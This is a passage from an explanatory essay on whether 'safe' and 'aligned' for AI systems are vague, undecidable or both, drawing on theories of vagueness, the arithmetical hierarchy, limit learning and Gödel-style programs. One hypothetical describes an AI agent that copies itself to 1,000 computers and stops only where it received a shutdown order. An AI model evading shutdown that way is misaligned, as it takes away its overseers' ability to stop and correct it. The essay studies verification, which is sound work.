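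A weaker form of the presupposition argument holds. The theorems presuppose that "safe", unlike a nonsense word, has enough meaning to pick out at least one clearly safe system and one clearly unsafe one. They don't presuppose that "safe" is exact, so people who cite them cannot claim that mathematics has shown the word to be well defined.

It also follows that no decidable property is a sharpening of "safe". An engineer might call a system safe if it passes 5,000 test questions. But some program passes them all and does something plainly dreadful in response to another question. That program is clearly unsafe, so the engineer has replaced the concept with a different one that is easier to check.

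This argument assumes that the two clear cases are clear because of the functions they compute. If people call a system clearly safe only when its code is easy to read, or when it answers within a second, then m may be neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. It begins by running the verifier on itself, which could make its code strange and its answers slow.

### Four properties of programs

A property can be vague, undecidable, or both. The properties discussed here are properties of programs that take no input and print text as they run, at most one character per step. A vague property counts here as decidable if every way of making it precise gives a decidable property, and as undecidable if every way gives an undecidable one.

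| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | Halts within 1,000 steps | Prints something rude within 1,000 steps |
| Undecidable | Ever halts | Ever prints something rude |

Running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it halts in that time and what it prints. Suppose it prints "Well, aren't you clever." Two friends who know who will read the remark, and in what circumstances, may still disagree about whether it is rude, and running the program again won't help them. Any definition of "rude" that settled every case would make the question decidable for texts of 1,000 characters or fewer, because there are finitely many such texts and a table could list the rude ones. The friends can disagree because the ordinary meaning of "rude" doesn't determine which table is correct.

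The reduction behind Rice's theorem also shows that "ever prints something rude" is undecidable. If a program silently runs p on x and then prints a crude insult, it prints something rude exactly when p halts on x. The insult is clearly rude, so the only difficulty is determining whether the program ever prints it.

Some programs raise both difficulties. One example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and prints "Well, aren't you clever" if it finds one. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program never prints anything, so the vagueness of "rude" would not matter, but a counterexample would show that it prints the remark, and the friends would still have to decide whether the remark is rude.

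### Three tests

Suppose we had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. We could also use it to determine whether a program ever prints something rude, once somebody had chosen a precise definition of "rude" that a program can apply. We would write a second program that runs the first and stops only when rude text appears, then use the oracle to check whether the second program stops. But the oracle couldn't determine which definition to choose, so it would remove the undecidability but not the vagueness.

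Some safety properties would need an oracle stronger than the halting oracle. One example is "gives an acceptable answer to every input", if the system may fail to answer at all. The halting oracle can determine whether the system answers any one input, but there are infinitely many inputs. A search for a failure would have to keep consulting the oracle, and the oracle covers only ordinary programs, so it can't determine whether that search will end. An oracle that also covered such searches could decide the property, given an exact and computable standard for "acceptable", but neither oracle could supply that standard.

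The second test replaces "rude" with a list of 200 words. A program now has the property if it ever prints a word on the list, spelled exactly as it appears there. The property is no longer vague, but it is still undecidable, since the program that runs p on x can print the first word on the list instead of an insult. The list isn't a sharpening of "rude", however, because "Your children must be ashamed of you" is clearly rude and contains no swear word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness suggests judging such replacements by how simple and fruitful they are and how much established usage they preserve, rather than by whether they are true.

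The third test is to consider only programs that fit in a memory of some fixed size. There are finitely many of these, so a table of right answers decides which of them halt, and for each precise definition of "rude", another table decides which of them ever print something rude. "Halts" still means that the program stops at some point. A large program may crash on a smaller computer, but that is a change in its behaviour rather than in the meaning of the word.

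A restriction of this kind can also remove borderline cases. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a world in which every man either has a full head of hair or has none. "Bald" would have no borderline cases there, but Fine still calls it vague because it could have some. So whether a property is decidable and whether it has actual borderline cases both depend on which things we consider, not on the meaning of the word alone. But limiting memory can make a property decidable without removing its borderline cases, because a program with little memory can still produce a borderline remark such as "Well, aren't you clever".

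The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also distinguishes between relative and absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" for people who can only look at him, although his mother could settle the matter with scales and a tape measure. This is a *relative* borderline case, because the question has an answer that the available method fails to find. In an *absolute* borderline case, no possible method would find an answer, because the question itself is flawed. If a verifier fails to reach a verdict on a program, that program is a borderline case only relative to that verifier, and a different verifier or a mathematical proof may settle it.

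### Vagueness as missing meaning

These tests treat vagueness as a gap in meaning. Fine's paper is the classic defence of that view, and it separates vagueness from undecidability on its first page. Vagueness, for Fine, is a deficiency of meaning, while undecidability is a lack of "possible knowledge". (Fine has in mind single sentences that people may be unable to prove or refute, and not the absence of a program for an infinite family of questions.)

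Fine illustrates the contrast with invented words for numbers. A number is "nice₁" if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13, with no rule for 13, 14 and 15. This word is vague, even though its rules are easy to apply. A number is "nice₃" if and only if it is greater than 15. It may be impossible to prove or refute that infinitely many pairs of nice₃ primes differ by two, but no part of that statement is vague.

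According to Fine's *supervaluationism*, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening counts a single shade as both.

Under supervaluationism, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise. The undecidability result "No program can determine, for every system, whether it is safe" meets this condition, so it is true even if "this system is safe" is neither true nor false for many systems.

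On every sharpening of "bald", there is a number n such that a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 hairs is not. Supervaluationism therefore counts "there is such a number" as true, although the number differs between sharpenings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, critics find it less than honest to assert that there is such a number and then add that of course there is no sharp threshold. This complaint doesn't apply to the undecidability proof, because the verifier is wrong about the same program m on every sharpening.

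Fine also says that speakers can close a gap in a word's meaning by making a linguistic decision that extends the meaning without changing it, such as ruling that 14 is nice₁. Such decisions cannot make "ever halts" decidable, because its meaning has no gap to fill.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, thought that some gaps in meaning cannot be closed in advance. In a 1945 paper, he called this *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. One of Waismann's examples is an animal that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" does not settle whether this animal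 would be one.

Waismann insisted that open texture isn't ordinary vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." To use Shapiro and Roberts's example, we can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. But we cannot write a rule for every strange creature that might turn up, because we don't know what they will be like. Fine roughly describes open texture when he describes a word that *could* have borderline cases.

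"Safe" probably has open texture too. Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture often appears when something people took for granted turns out to be false. For example, people who write a rule that an AI agent must accept shutdown take for granted that there is one agent to shut down. If an agent has copied itself to 1,000 computers and stops only on the one where it received the order, they may find that they never decided what the rule requires.

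This can look like undecidability, because in both cases a finite set of rules leaves something out. Pérez-Acle proved that a rulebook that never admits a rule-breaking program always fails to admit some harmless one. But that program was harmless all along, whereas the question about the gigantic cat had no right answer, and speakers would have to decide on one.

Waismann moved quickly between meaning and checking. He wrote that many statements can't be conclusively verified, and connected this with the fact that most empirical concepts have no limits in some directions. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes him for failing to separate semantic points from epistemic ones, and for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The first criticism is important here because a gap in the meaning of "cat" would explain why no test could be conclusive, but the lack of a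 conclusive test doesn't show that the meaning has a gap.

The word "halts" can have open texture when people apply it to physical machines. For example, its meaning may not settle whether a program has halted if a laptop's battery dies in the middle of a calculation. The undecidability proofs avoid such questions because they concern abstract machines, for which halting is mathematically defined.

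### Vagueness as ignorance

Of these theories of vagueness, epistemicism makes vagueness most like undecidability. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he describes borderline cases as "just cases of unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason". If he is right, "rude" applies to an exact set of things, just as "ever halts" does, and in both cases there are facts that people may be unable to discover. In *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, Wright (2021) compares epistemicism with Platonism in mathematics, the view that every mathematical statement is true or false whether or not anyone can prove it.

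Even epistemicism, the theory on which vagueness most resembles undecidability, implies that some of the standard examples of vague words are decidable. One is "small" as applied to whole numbers, where Williamson supposes that 17 is a borderline case. If epistemicism is true, there is a largest small number, k. A program that compares its input with k gives the right answer for every number, so "small" is decidable. Nobody can find out which program this is, because nobody can find out what k is. By the same reasoning, "bald" is decidable if it depends only on the number of hairs.

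Vague and undecidable properties also differ in what people cannot know about them. According to epistemicism, nobody can know whether 17 is small. The undecidability of halting means that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but this doesn't make it impossible to know whether a particular program halts.

The ignorance also has different causes. Williamson argues that the meaning of a vague word depends on how people use it, in ways too fine for them to notice. If speakers had used "bald" slightly differently, its meaning would have been slightly more demanding, and the word might not have applied to a man it now applies to, even if his hair were exactly the same. Speakers can't tell which of these meanings their word has, so even a correct guess about a borderline case would be partly luck. Nothing similar explains why we can't tell whether some program halts,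 because we may know precisely what "halts" means and still not know whether the program does.

Wright finds little reason to accept hidden boundaries. Williamson's argument shows at most that if there is a sharp boundary, people cannot locate it. Wright's example of a hidden boundary is a line of 100 soldiers in order of height, from 6 feet 6 inches down to 5 feet 6, with an observer judging by eye which of them are at least 5 feet 10. The observer confidently says "yes" at one end and "no" at the other, and hesitates in between. People hesitate in the same way over "bald", and epistemicists think the cause is similar. But a tape measure would settle every case with the soldiers, and nobody has described anything that would do the same for "bald". Halting lies between these two examples, because no single method works for all programs, but a proof may settle any given one.

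Wright also notices that people are tolerant about borderline cases. If one person thinks that a shade is just about yellow and another can't decide, we don't conclude that either has made a mistake. Wright takes this tolerance as a reason to be agnostic about whether statements about borderline cases are always true or false. He models this position on intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that takes a similar attitude to unproved statements. We are much less tolerant about halting. If one person says that a program will stop and another says that it won't, one of them is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which.

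Williamson argues that there is a fact to know even in borderline cases. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose several cooperative and omniscient helpers look at a borderline heap of sand, and we tell each to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all do as we asked, either all say "yes" or none do, which suggests that there is a fact for them to report. Dorr replies that if the heap is borderline, it is also unclear whether a helper who says "yes" has done as we asked, so there is no reason to expect them all to respond alike.

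Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, makes a similar point with a glass that is two-thirds full. Someone who knew all the relevant facts still wouldn't want to answer yes or no if asked whether the glass is "pretty full". We also hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because we lack information.

If we told the omniscient helpers to say "yes" if and only if a certain program halts, Dorr's reply would not ordinarily be available, because it would be clear what counted as following the instruction. But "halts" means "stops after finitely many steps", so if "finite" were indeterminate in some cases, "halts" could be too. Field (1998), in *Simpson query*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, argues that the notion of a set has an indeterminacy much like vagueness, so that some statements about infinite sets that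 the axioms neither prove nor refute have no determinate truth value. Field is reluctant to extend this to statements about whole numbers and thinks our use of "finite" is probably determinate, but regards the more extreme view as coherent. Anyone who accepted that view would have to say that "ever halts" has indeterminate cases, and would need an argument about the word "finite" to show this, because the undecidability of halting would not be enough.

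### Vagueness as a program that never answers

Changizi (1999), in *Vagueness, Rationality And Undecidability*, tries to explain why vagueness exists at all by deriving it from undecidability. In the popular version, Science 2.0's *Why Meanings Must Be Fuzzy*, people apply a concept such as "heap" by running a program in their heads. If 82 grains of sand are a borderline case, this is because the program never halts on that input. On this theory, the borderline region has no clear edges because nobody can be sure that a program still running won't return an answer later.

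This is a theory about how people think, and it faces some difficulties. A program can fail to halt on a question that another program answers easily. If "heap" depended only on the number of grains, any sharp threshold would be decidable, so undecidability alone can't explain why people don't use a program that always answers. Even if people have no general way to tell which programs always answer, they could give any program a time limit and answer "not a heap" when it runs out. People also seem to recognize borderline cases with some confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a pupil who doesn't see that "noonish" has borderline cases hasn't learned the word. A program that never halts, however, doesn't report that a case is borderline.

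Suppose that Changizi's theory is correct and we ask the halting oracle about 82 grains. We learn that the program in our heads will never halt. We then know for certain that 82 grains are a borderline case, so the borderline region now has sharp edges and the higher-order vagueness is gone. The ordinary vagueness remains, because we still have no answer to whether 82 grains are a heap.

The theory also doesn't show that undecidable properties are vague. If the programs in our heads sometimes fail to halt, that might explain why some words, including "safe", have borderline cases. But "ever halts" would still have no borderline cases, even though it is undecidable, unless "finite" is indeterminate.

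## What different definitions of "safe" would need for proof or refutation

If "safe" means that a program never does harm, one harmful act proves it unsafe. If "safe" means that it eventually answers every question, a year of silence doesn't prove it unsafe, because the answer may still come, and a thousand prompt answers don't prove it safe, because it may never answer the next question. Both properties are undecidable, but the second is harder to check because of its logical form.

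### Counting "for every" and "there is"

Assume that a program can recognize whether a system does harm on a given input within a given number of steps. This requires somebody to have made "harm" exact. "Never does harm" then means:

- For every input x and every number of steps n, the system does no harm on x within n steps.

A program can check the condition that follows "for every" by running the system on x for n steps. Logicians call a property of this form Π₁ ("pi one"). The opposite property, "does harm at some point", begins with "there is an input x and a number of steps n", and they call this form Σ₁ ("sigma one").

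A program can list every harmful system by running all systems on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and adding each one that does harm. No program can list exactly the harmless systems. If one could, we could decide whether any given system "never does harm" by running both programs and waiting for the system to appear on one of the lists, but that question is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita shows that safety across all finite configurations is undecidable in the same way, and calls it "co-RE-complete". A search through the configurations will find a violation if there is one, but no program can list exactly the properties that hold in every finite configuration.

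Other definitions use both phrases. "Always eventually gives an acceptable answer" means:

- For every input x, there is a number of steps n such that the system gives an acceptable answer to x within n steps.

This form is Π₂, because it begins with "for every" and then switches once to "there is". If we number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, "does harm on only finitely many inputs" means:

- There is a number u such that, for every input x after u and every number of steps n, the system does no harm on x within n steps.

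This form is Σ₂. Further switches give Π₃, Σ₃ and so on. The classification is called the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s.

| Definition | Grade | Can finitely many observations refute it? | Can they establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm at some point | Σ₁ | No | Yes |
| Never does harm | Π₁ | Yes | No |
| Always eventually gives an acceptable answer | Π₂ | Only if the system stops without giving one | No |
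| Does harm on only finitely many inputs | Σ₂ | No | No |

The table is about watching a system run. Somebody who reads the code may do better.

The Π₂ definition is hard to check even for a simple program. Suppose a program takes a number n, searches for two primes above n that differ by two, and returns the first pair it finds. It answers every request if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. A billion answers wouldn't prove that it always answers, since the pair it just returned might be the last, and a long wait wouldn't refute it, since the next pair might be slightly further on. The Σ₂ definition is no easier to check, because a system that has done harm on 400 inputs may never do any more, while a system with a perfect record may do harm on every input from now on.

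Kleene proved in 1943 that the grades are distinct. For example, "halts on every input" has no Π₁ or Σ₂ definition. But a definition can make a property look harder than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the example of even numbers. "There is a number y such that y + y = x" looks like a Σ₁ definition, but y can't be larger than x, so a program has only finitely many numbers to try. A property's grade is therefore that of its simplest definition.

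Small changes in meaning can also change the grade. If a system must give an acceptable answer within one second for each character of the question, the definition no longer needs the words "there is a number of steps". It is then Π₁, and one late answer refutes the claim that the system is safe. A system that takes two seconds per character fails this definition but may satisfy the original one. Adding the word "permanent" can raise the grade. "Never does permanent harm" means that for every harm there is a later time by which it has been repaired. This is Π₂ even if a program can recognize both harm and repair, and a single harmful act no longer refutes the claim of safety.

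### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists draw a related distinction between *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977 for programs in which several processes run at once. If the processes share a printer, one safety property is that no two of them use it at the same time, and one liveness property is that every request to print is eventually served.

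*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness properties. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, which repeats the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued into a run that satisfies it.

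"Safety" in this sense differs from the ordinary meaning of "safe". People may call an AI system safe only if it eventually hands back control when asked, but that requirement is a liveness property.

Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, a programmer can look for a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event. To prove a liveness property, the programmer can look for a quantity, such as the number of people ahead in a queue, that keeps falling until the good event happens and can't fall forever.

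Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "stops with the right result" combines "never stops with a wrong result" and "stops".

A safety property gives a Π₁ definition if a program can recognize the bad event when it happens, as we have assumed for harm, but other safety properties may not. Suppose an AI assistant must never give a user a program that runs forever. This is a safety property, because nothing the assistant does later can undo a violation. But recognizing a violation requires recognizing that the program will never halt. The definition is Π₂: for every program the assistant gives a user, there is a number of steps within which the program halts.

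Alpern and Schneider thought it "naive" to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined. They asked anyone who wanted a narrower definition of liveness to produce a property that satisfies theirs but doesn't seem to be a liveness property. Looking for such counterexamples is also a reasonable way to test definitions of "aligned".

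### Is a system that never answers aligned?

The undecidability proof by Melo and colleagues uses a judge function that accepts or rejects a system's output. If a system runs forever on some question without answering, there is no output to judge, so the judge alone doesn't determine whether the system is aligned.

The paper supports both answers. Its background section describes alignment partly as never producing harmful output, and a silent system meets that condition. Its formal proof assumes the opposite. The proof builds a new program that first runs some program M on an input i. If M never halts, the new program never answers, and the proof assumes that it then lacks the property in question.

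There are therefore two definitions to consider:

- **Permissive:** for every input x and every number of steps n, if the system answers x within n steps, the judge accepts the answer.
- **Demanding:** for every input x, there is a number of steps n such that the system answers x within n steps and the judge accepts the answer.

The permissive definition, which is Π₁, requires only that a system never give an unacceptable answer (a safety property), so a system that never answers counts as aligned. The demanding definition, which is Π₂, rules out silent systems by also requiring that the system always answer (a liveness property).

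Alignment is undecidable under both definitions, but a proof from the halting problem needs a different program for each. For the demanding definition, the program can run M on i and then give an acceptable answer to whatever question it received, so it is aligned if and only if M halts on i. This program doesn't work for the permissive definition, under which it is aligned whether or not M halts. For that definition, the program should run M on i and then answer at least one question in a way the judge rejects, so it is aligned if and only if M never halts on i. This second program doesn't work for the demanding definition, under which it is misaligned in both cases. Anyone writing the proof must therefore first decide whether a program that never answers can be aligned, and that choice doesn't follow from computability theory.

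Melo and colleagues' informal self-referential argument avoids the problem. Its program always answers, so both definitions classify it the same way. Systems that never answer are borderline cases of "aligned", which the two definitions make precise in different ways by classifying these systems differently. Alignment is undecidable under both, but its degree of undecidability depends on which definition people choose.

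A program that tries more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually expose any system that is misaligned under the permissive definition, but under the demanding definition it will miss systems whose only fault is that they sometimes fail to answer. Two engineers may agree that a system will never answer a certain question and still disagree about whether it is aligned. More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they define "aligned" differently.

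Melo and colleagues want a more demanding definition of alignment, which requires a system to always reach a final state. They illustrate the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. But the broom floods the house, which "never does harm" already forbids, so the story doesn't show that inaction is itself a failure. A fire alarm that never sounds would be a better example. However, a chatbot that freezes when somebody asks how to make a poison has harmed nobody. People probably want different definitions for different systems.

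The global counter that Melo and colleagues propose makes alignment easier to check, but requiring a system to stop eventually does not, because that requirement is itself a Π₂ condition.

Gumbau Mezquita explicitly assumes that a system that never answers anything is not safe. Under this assumption, the paper argues that no program can determine in general whether a system's safety status will stay the same after it next changes its own code. The paper's sample property, "gives an output on every input", is Π₂.

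### Guessing until a violation appears

A checker can be useful even if it sometimes has to change its answer. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied procedures that keep making guesses. A property is *decidable in the limit* if there is a program that, for every system, changes its guess only finitely many times and ends with the right one. "Never does harm" is decidable in the limit by a simple method:

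```
guess "safe"
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    run the system on the first n inputs for n steps each
    if it does harm:
        guess "unsafe" from now on
```

If the system is safe, the first guess is right and never changes. If it is unsafe, the harm eventually appears and the guess changes once. The method therefore reaches the right answer about every system after at most one change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a general account of inquiry along these lines, much of it due to the philosopher Kevin Kelly. In its main example, an ornithologist examines ravens one after another to find out whether they are all black. A bold ornithologist guesses "all black" until a raven of another colour appears, and so ends up with the right answer either way. A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence never answers the question if all the ravens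 are black. Similarly, an inspector who waits for observations to prove that a system is safe will never call even a safe system safe.

The bold method gives no signal when its guess has become final. The encyclopedia's entry quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. For programs, we can prove that no such signal is available in general. If a program could calculate, for each system, a stage after which the guess would never change, we could run the method up to that stage and read off the guess. "Never does harm" would then be decidable, which it is not.

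This is a serious limitation for anyone who has to decide by a deadline whether to release a system. The method outputs "safe" after a single harmless step and also after a year of harmless runs, without reporting how likely that guess is to be right. It revises the guess only after a run has caused harm. Unlike a non-black raven, a harmful AI system may do damage, so the runs would have to take place in a simulation where the harm isn't real.

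Kelly's approach also compares methods by how often an inquirer who follows them has to change answers. On this measure, "safe" is a better first guess than "unsafe". An inquirer who starts with "unsafe" must switch to "safe" after enough harmless runs, to avoid being wrong forever about safe systems, and may have to switch back if the system later causes harm. But this measure doesn't account for how bad each mistake is, and releasing a dangerous system may be much worse than holding back a safe one. An engineer can consistently use "safe" as a working guess and still refuse to release the system. The approach also allows an inquirer to say "no opinion yet".

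For some properties, a program may have to change its guess more than once. To check "answers this question and never does harm", it can guess "no" until the system answers, then "yes", and then "no" again if the system does harm. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the properties decidable in the limit are exactly those that a program could decide with a halting oracle. They are also exactly the properties with both a Π₂ and a Σ₂ definition, a result that the online text *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* credits to Putnam and Gold.

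"Always eventually gives an acceptable answer" and "does harm on only finitely many inputs" each have only one of these two kinds of definition, so neither is decidable in the limit. For example, suppose an inquirer watches a system handle one request after another and keeps guessing whether it will do harm finitely or infinitely often. The system does harm once each time the inquirer guesses "finitely often", and otherwise behaves well. If the inquirer eventually stops making that guess, the system does no more harm, so the inquirer is wrong. If the inquirer keeps returning to that guess, the system does harm infinitely often, and the inquirer never settles on the right answer.

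Background knowledge can make such a question answerable. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two hypotheses about swans: all but finitely many are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observed swans can refute either one. But if the inquirer knows that one of them is true, they can start with either guess and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, the inquirer will eventually reach the true hypothesis and stop switching.

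The same rule would work for an AI system if people knew that it either did harm only finitely often or behaved well only finitely often. A system that does harm once in every thousand requests fits neither description. Someone who used the rule on that system would settle on the answer that it does harm only finitely often, and would never correct the mistake.

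## Single systems whose safety cannot be proved

Given an exact definition of "safe", no single system's safety is undecidable. For any particular chatbot, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell which. The same is true of whether a single program halts.

A claim about one system can have a different problem, which is that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms people accept. Logicians often call such a claim "undecidable" too, but *independent* is less confusing. A claim is independent of a particular formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check whether a text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard set theory, is much stronger, and nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from it. A sentence may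 be independent of PA but provable in ZFC, so whether a claim is "unprovable" depends on the theory.

### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that theories of this kind always leave something open. In its modern form, the theorem says that if a theory is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, and can carry out basic arithmetic, then some sentence is independent of it. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a short version about machines that stop, which is easy to restate for machines that do harm. Let T be the theory and let g be this program:

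```
g:
    for each text s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in T that g never does harm:
            do harm
```

Suppose T proves that g never does harm. Then g eventually finds the proof and does harm. T can prove the result of any finite computation, so it also proves that g does harm, which makes T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that g is harmless, so g never finds such a proof and never does harm.

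T doesn't prove that g does harm either, as long as T proves no false claims about what programs do. (In 1936 Barkley Rosser used a slightly different sentence to show that consistency alone is enough.) Pérez-Acle's harmless program, which a cautious rulebook never permits, works the same way, with the rulebook's permission in place of a proof.

The argument about g is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then g never does harm". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that g never does harm, which a consistent T cannot do. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

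As with halting, for every such theory there is a harmless program that the theory can't prove harmless, but each harmless program can be proved harmless in some such theory. Anyone with grounds to think that T is consistent can add "T is consistent" to the axioms, and the new theory proves that g is harmless. There is then another harmless program, similar to g, that the new theory can't prove harmless.

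Undecidability and independence are different but connected. If T correctly proved whether each program halts, a program could decide halting by searching T's proofs until it found the relevant one. No program can decide halting, so any theory that proves only true claims about programs must fail to settle whether some programs halt.

### A program that tests the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is true if and only if a certain inequality holds for every whole number n from 1 upwards:

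σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × log H(n)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly. For the prime 13, it holds easily, with 14 on the left and about 31 on the right.

Program A does harm if it finds a number that violates the inequality:

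```
A:
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        for n = 1 to k:
            r = right side of the inequality, to within 1/k
            if (sum of the divisors of n) > r + 1/k:
                do harm
```

The allowance of 1/k prevents false alarms from rounding, and because it shrinks, any violation would eventually show up. Programs like A can be quite small. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reports a machine with 744 states, written with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear in 2016, that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis has a counterexample. (A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer, and its states are roughly the rows in its table of instructions.)

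For a long time nobody knew whether A was safe. Then, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof showed that A had been safe all along. It changed what people know about A, but it didn't change A or what "never does harm" requires of it, so the question of whether A is safe meant the same thing before the proof as it did afterward.

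The proof also shows how little human understanding a safety proof may need. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. Within a day, several independent checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People are still working out how to explain the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and leaves those to the Lean version.

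Two of the checkers each come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Both of these proofs rely on set theory, so they are reassuring only if set theory is consistent.

### A program that looks for contradictions

Program B does harm if it finds a contradiction in ZFC:

```
B:
    for each text s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in ZFC that 0 = 1:
            do harm
```

If ZFC is consistent, B never does harm, and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. If ZFC is inconsistent, B will eventually do harm, but ZFC then proves every sentence, including the false one that B is harmless. So B is harmless if and only if ZFC cannot prove that it is, and anyone who shows that ZFC cannot prove B harmless has also shown that B is harmless.

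B's safety is independent of ZFC only if ZFC also cannot prove that B does harm. A consistent theory could in principle prove the false claim that it is inconsistent, so ruling out a proof of harm requires slightly more than consistency. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* therefore assumes that the theory is consistent and sound, meaning that what it proves is true.

The wiki also lists the smallest known Turing machines whose halting is independent of set theory. The first, by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson in May 2016, had 7,910 states and relied on an unpublished proof by Harvey Friedman. Later machines search for a contradiction directly, as B does. The record was 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, the smallest in the wiki's table, and formalized it with Claude.

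The table lists these as machines for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Omitting that axiom makes no difference, as Ligocki and House explain in an exchange about the 432-state machine. That machine also omits the axiom of regularity, but a known procedure converts any contradiction in ZFC into one in the smaller theory, so the machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Shawn Ligocki warned that such machines might contain small bugs because nobody had formally verified them. The three latest records have computer-checked verifications.

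A smaller machine isn't always harder to prove safe. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine, found in November with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that halts if and only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. New Foundations has the same strength as a weakened form of set theory that ZFC proves consistent, so ZFC can prove that the 192-state machine never halts. Mathematicians have also determined which machines with five states or fewer halt, using a mixture of general tests and individual proofs.

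Some theories stronger than ZFC can prove that B is safe, such as ZFC with an added axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set. Such a proof would not reassure anyone who doubts ZFC, because any contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in the stronger theory. Most mathematicians trust ZFC for other reasons, such as its long record of use without a contradiction. An engineer who had to make B safe could delete B's last line without settling whether ZFC is consistent.

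### Does complexity make compliance unprovable?

B is a very short program, yet ZFC can't prove it safe. By contrast, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI system obeys a policy, because some cases are too complex.

Hasan writes one interaction as x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩, where z is the input, y is the system's output and Π is the policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. K(x), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a program that prints a million random digits almost certainly has to list them, so their complexity is high.

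The theorem is that for any sound theory T there is a limit on n above which T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof uses a program that searches through T's proofs until it finds one of such a statement, then prints x. The program contains only a description of T and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so for large enough n the program is shorter than n bits. If it finds such a proof and prints x, then K(x) is less than n, and T has proved something false.

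This is correct, but the contradiction comes entirely from K(x) > n and doesn't depend on P(x). The argument is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof that a theory can prove only limited claims about complexity. The same reasoning shows that T can't prove "2 + 2 = 4 and K(x) > n" when n is large, even though T can prove 2 + 2 = 4.

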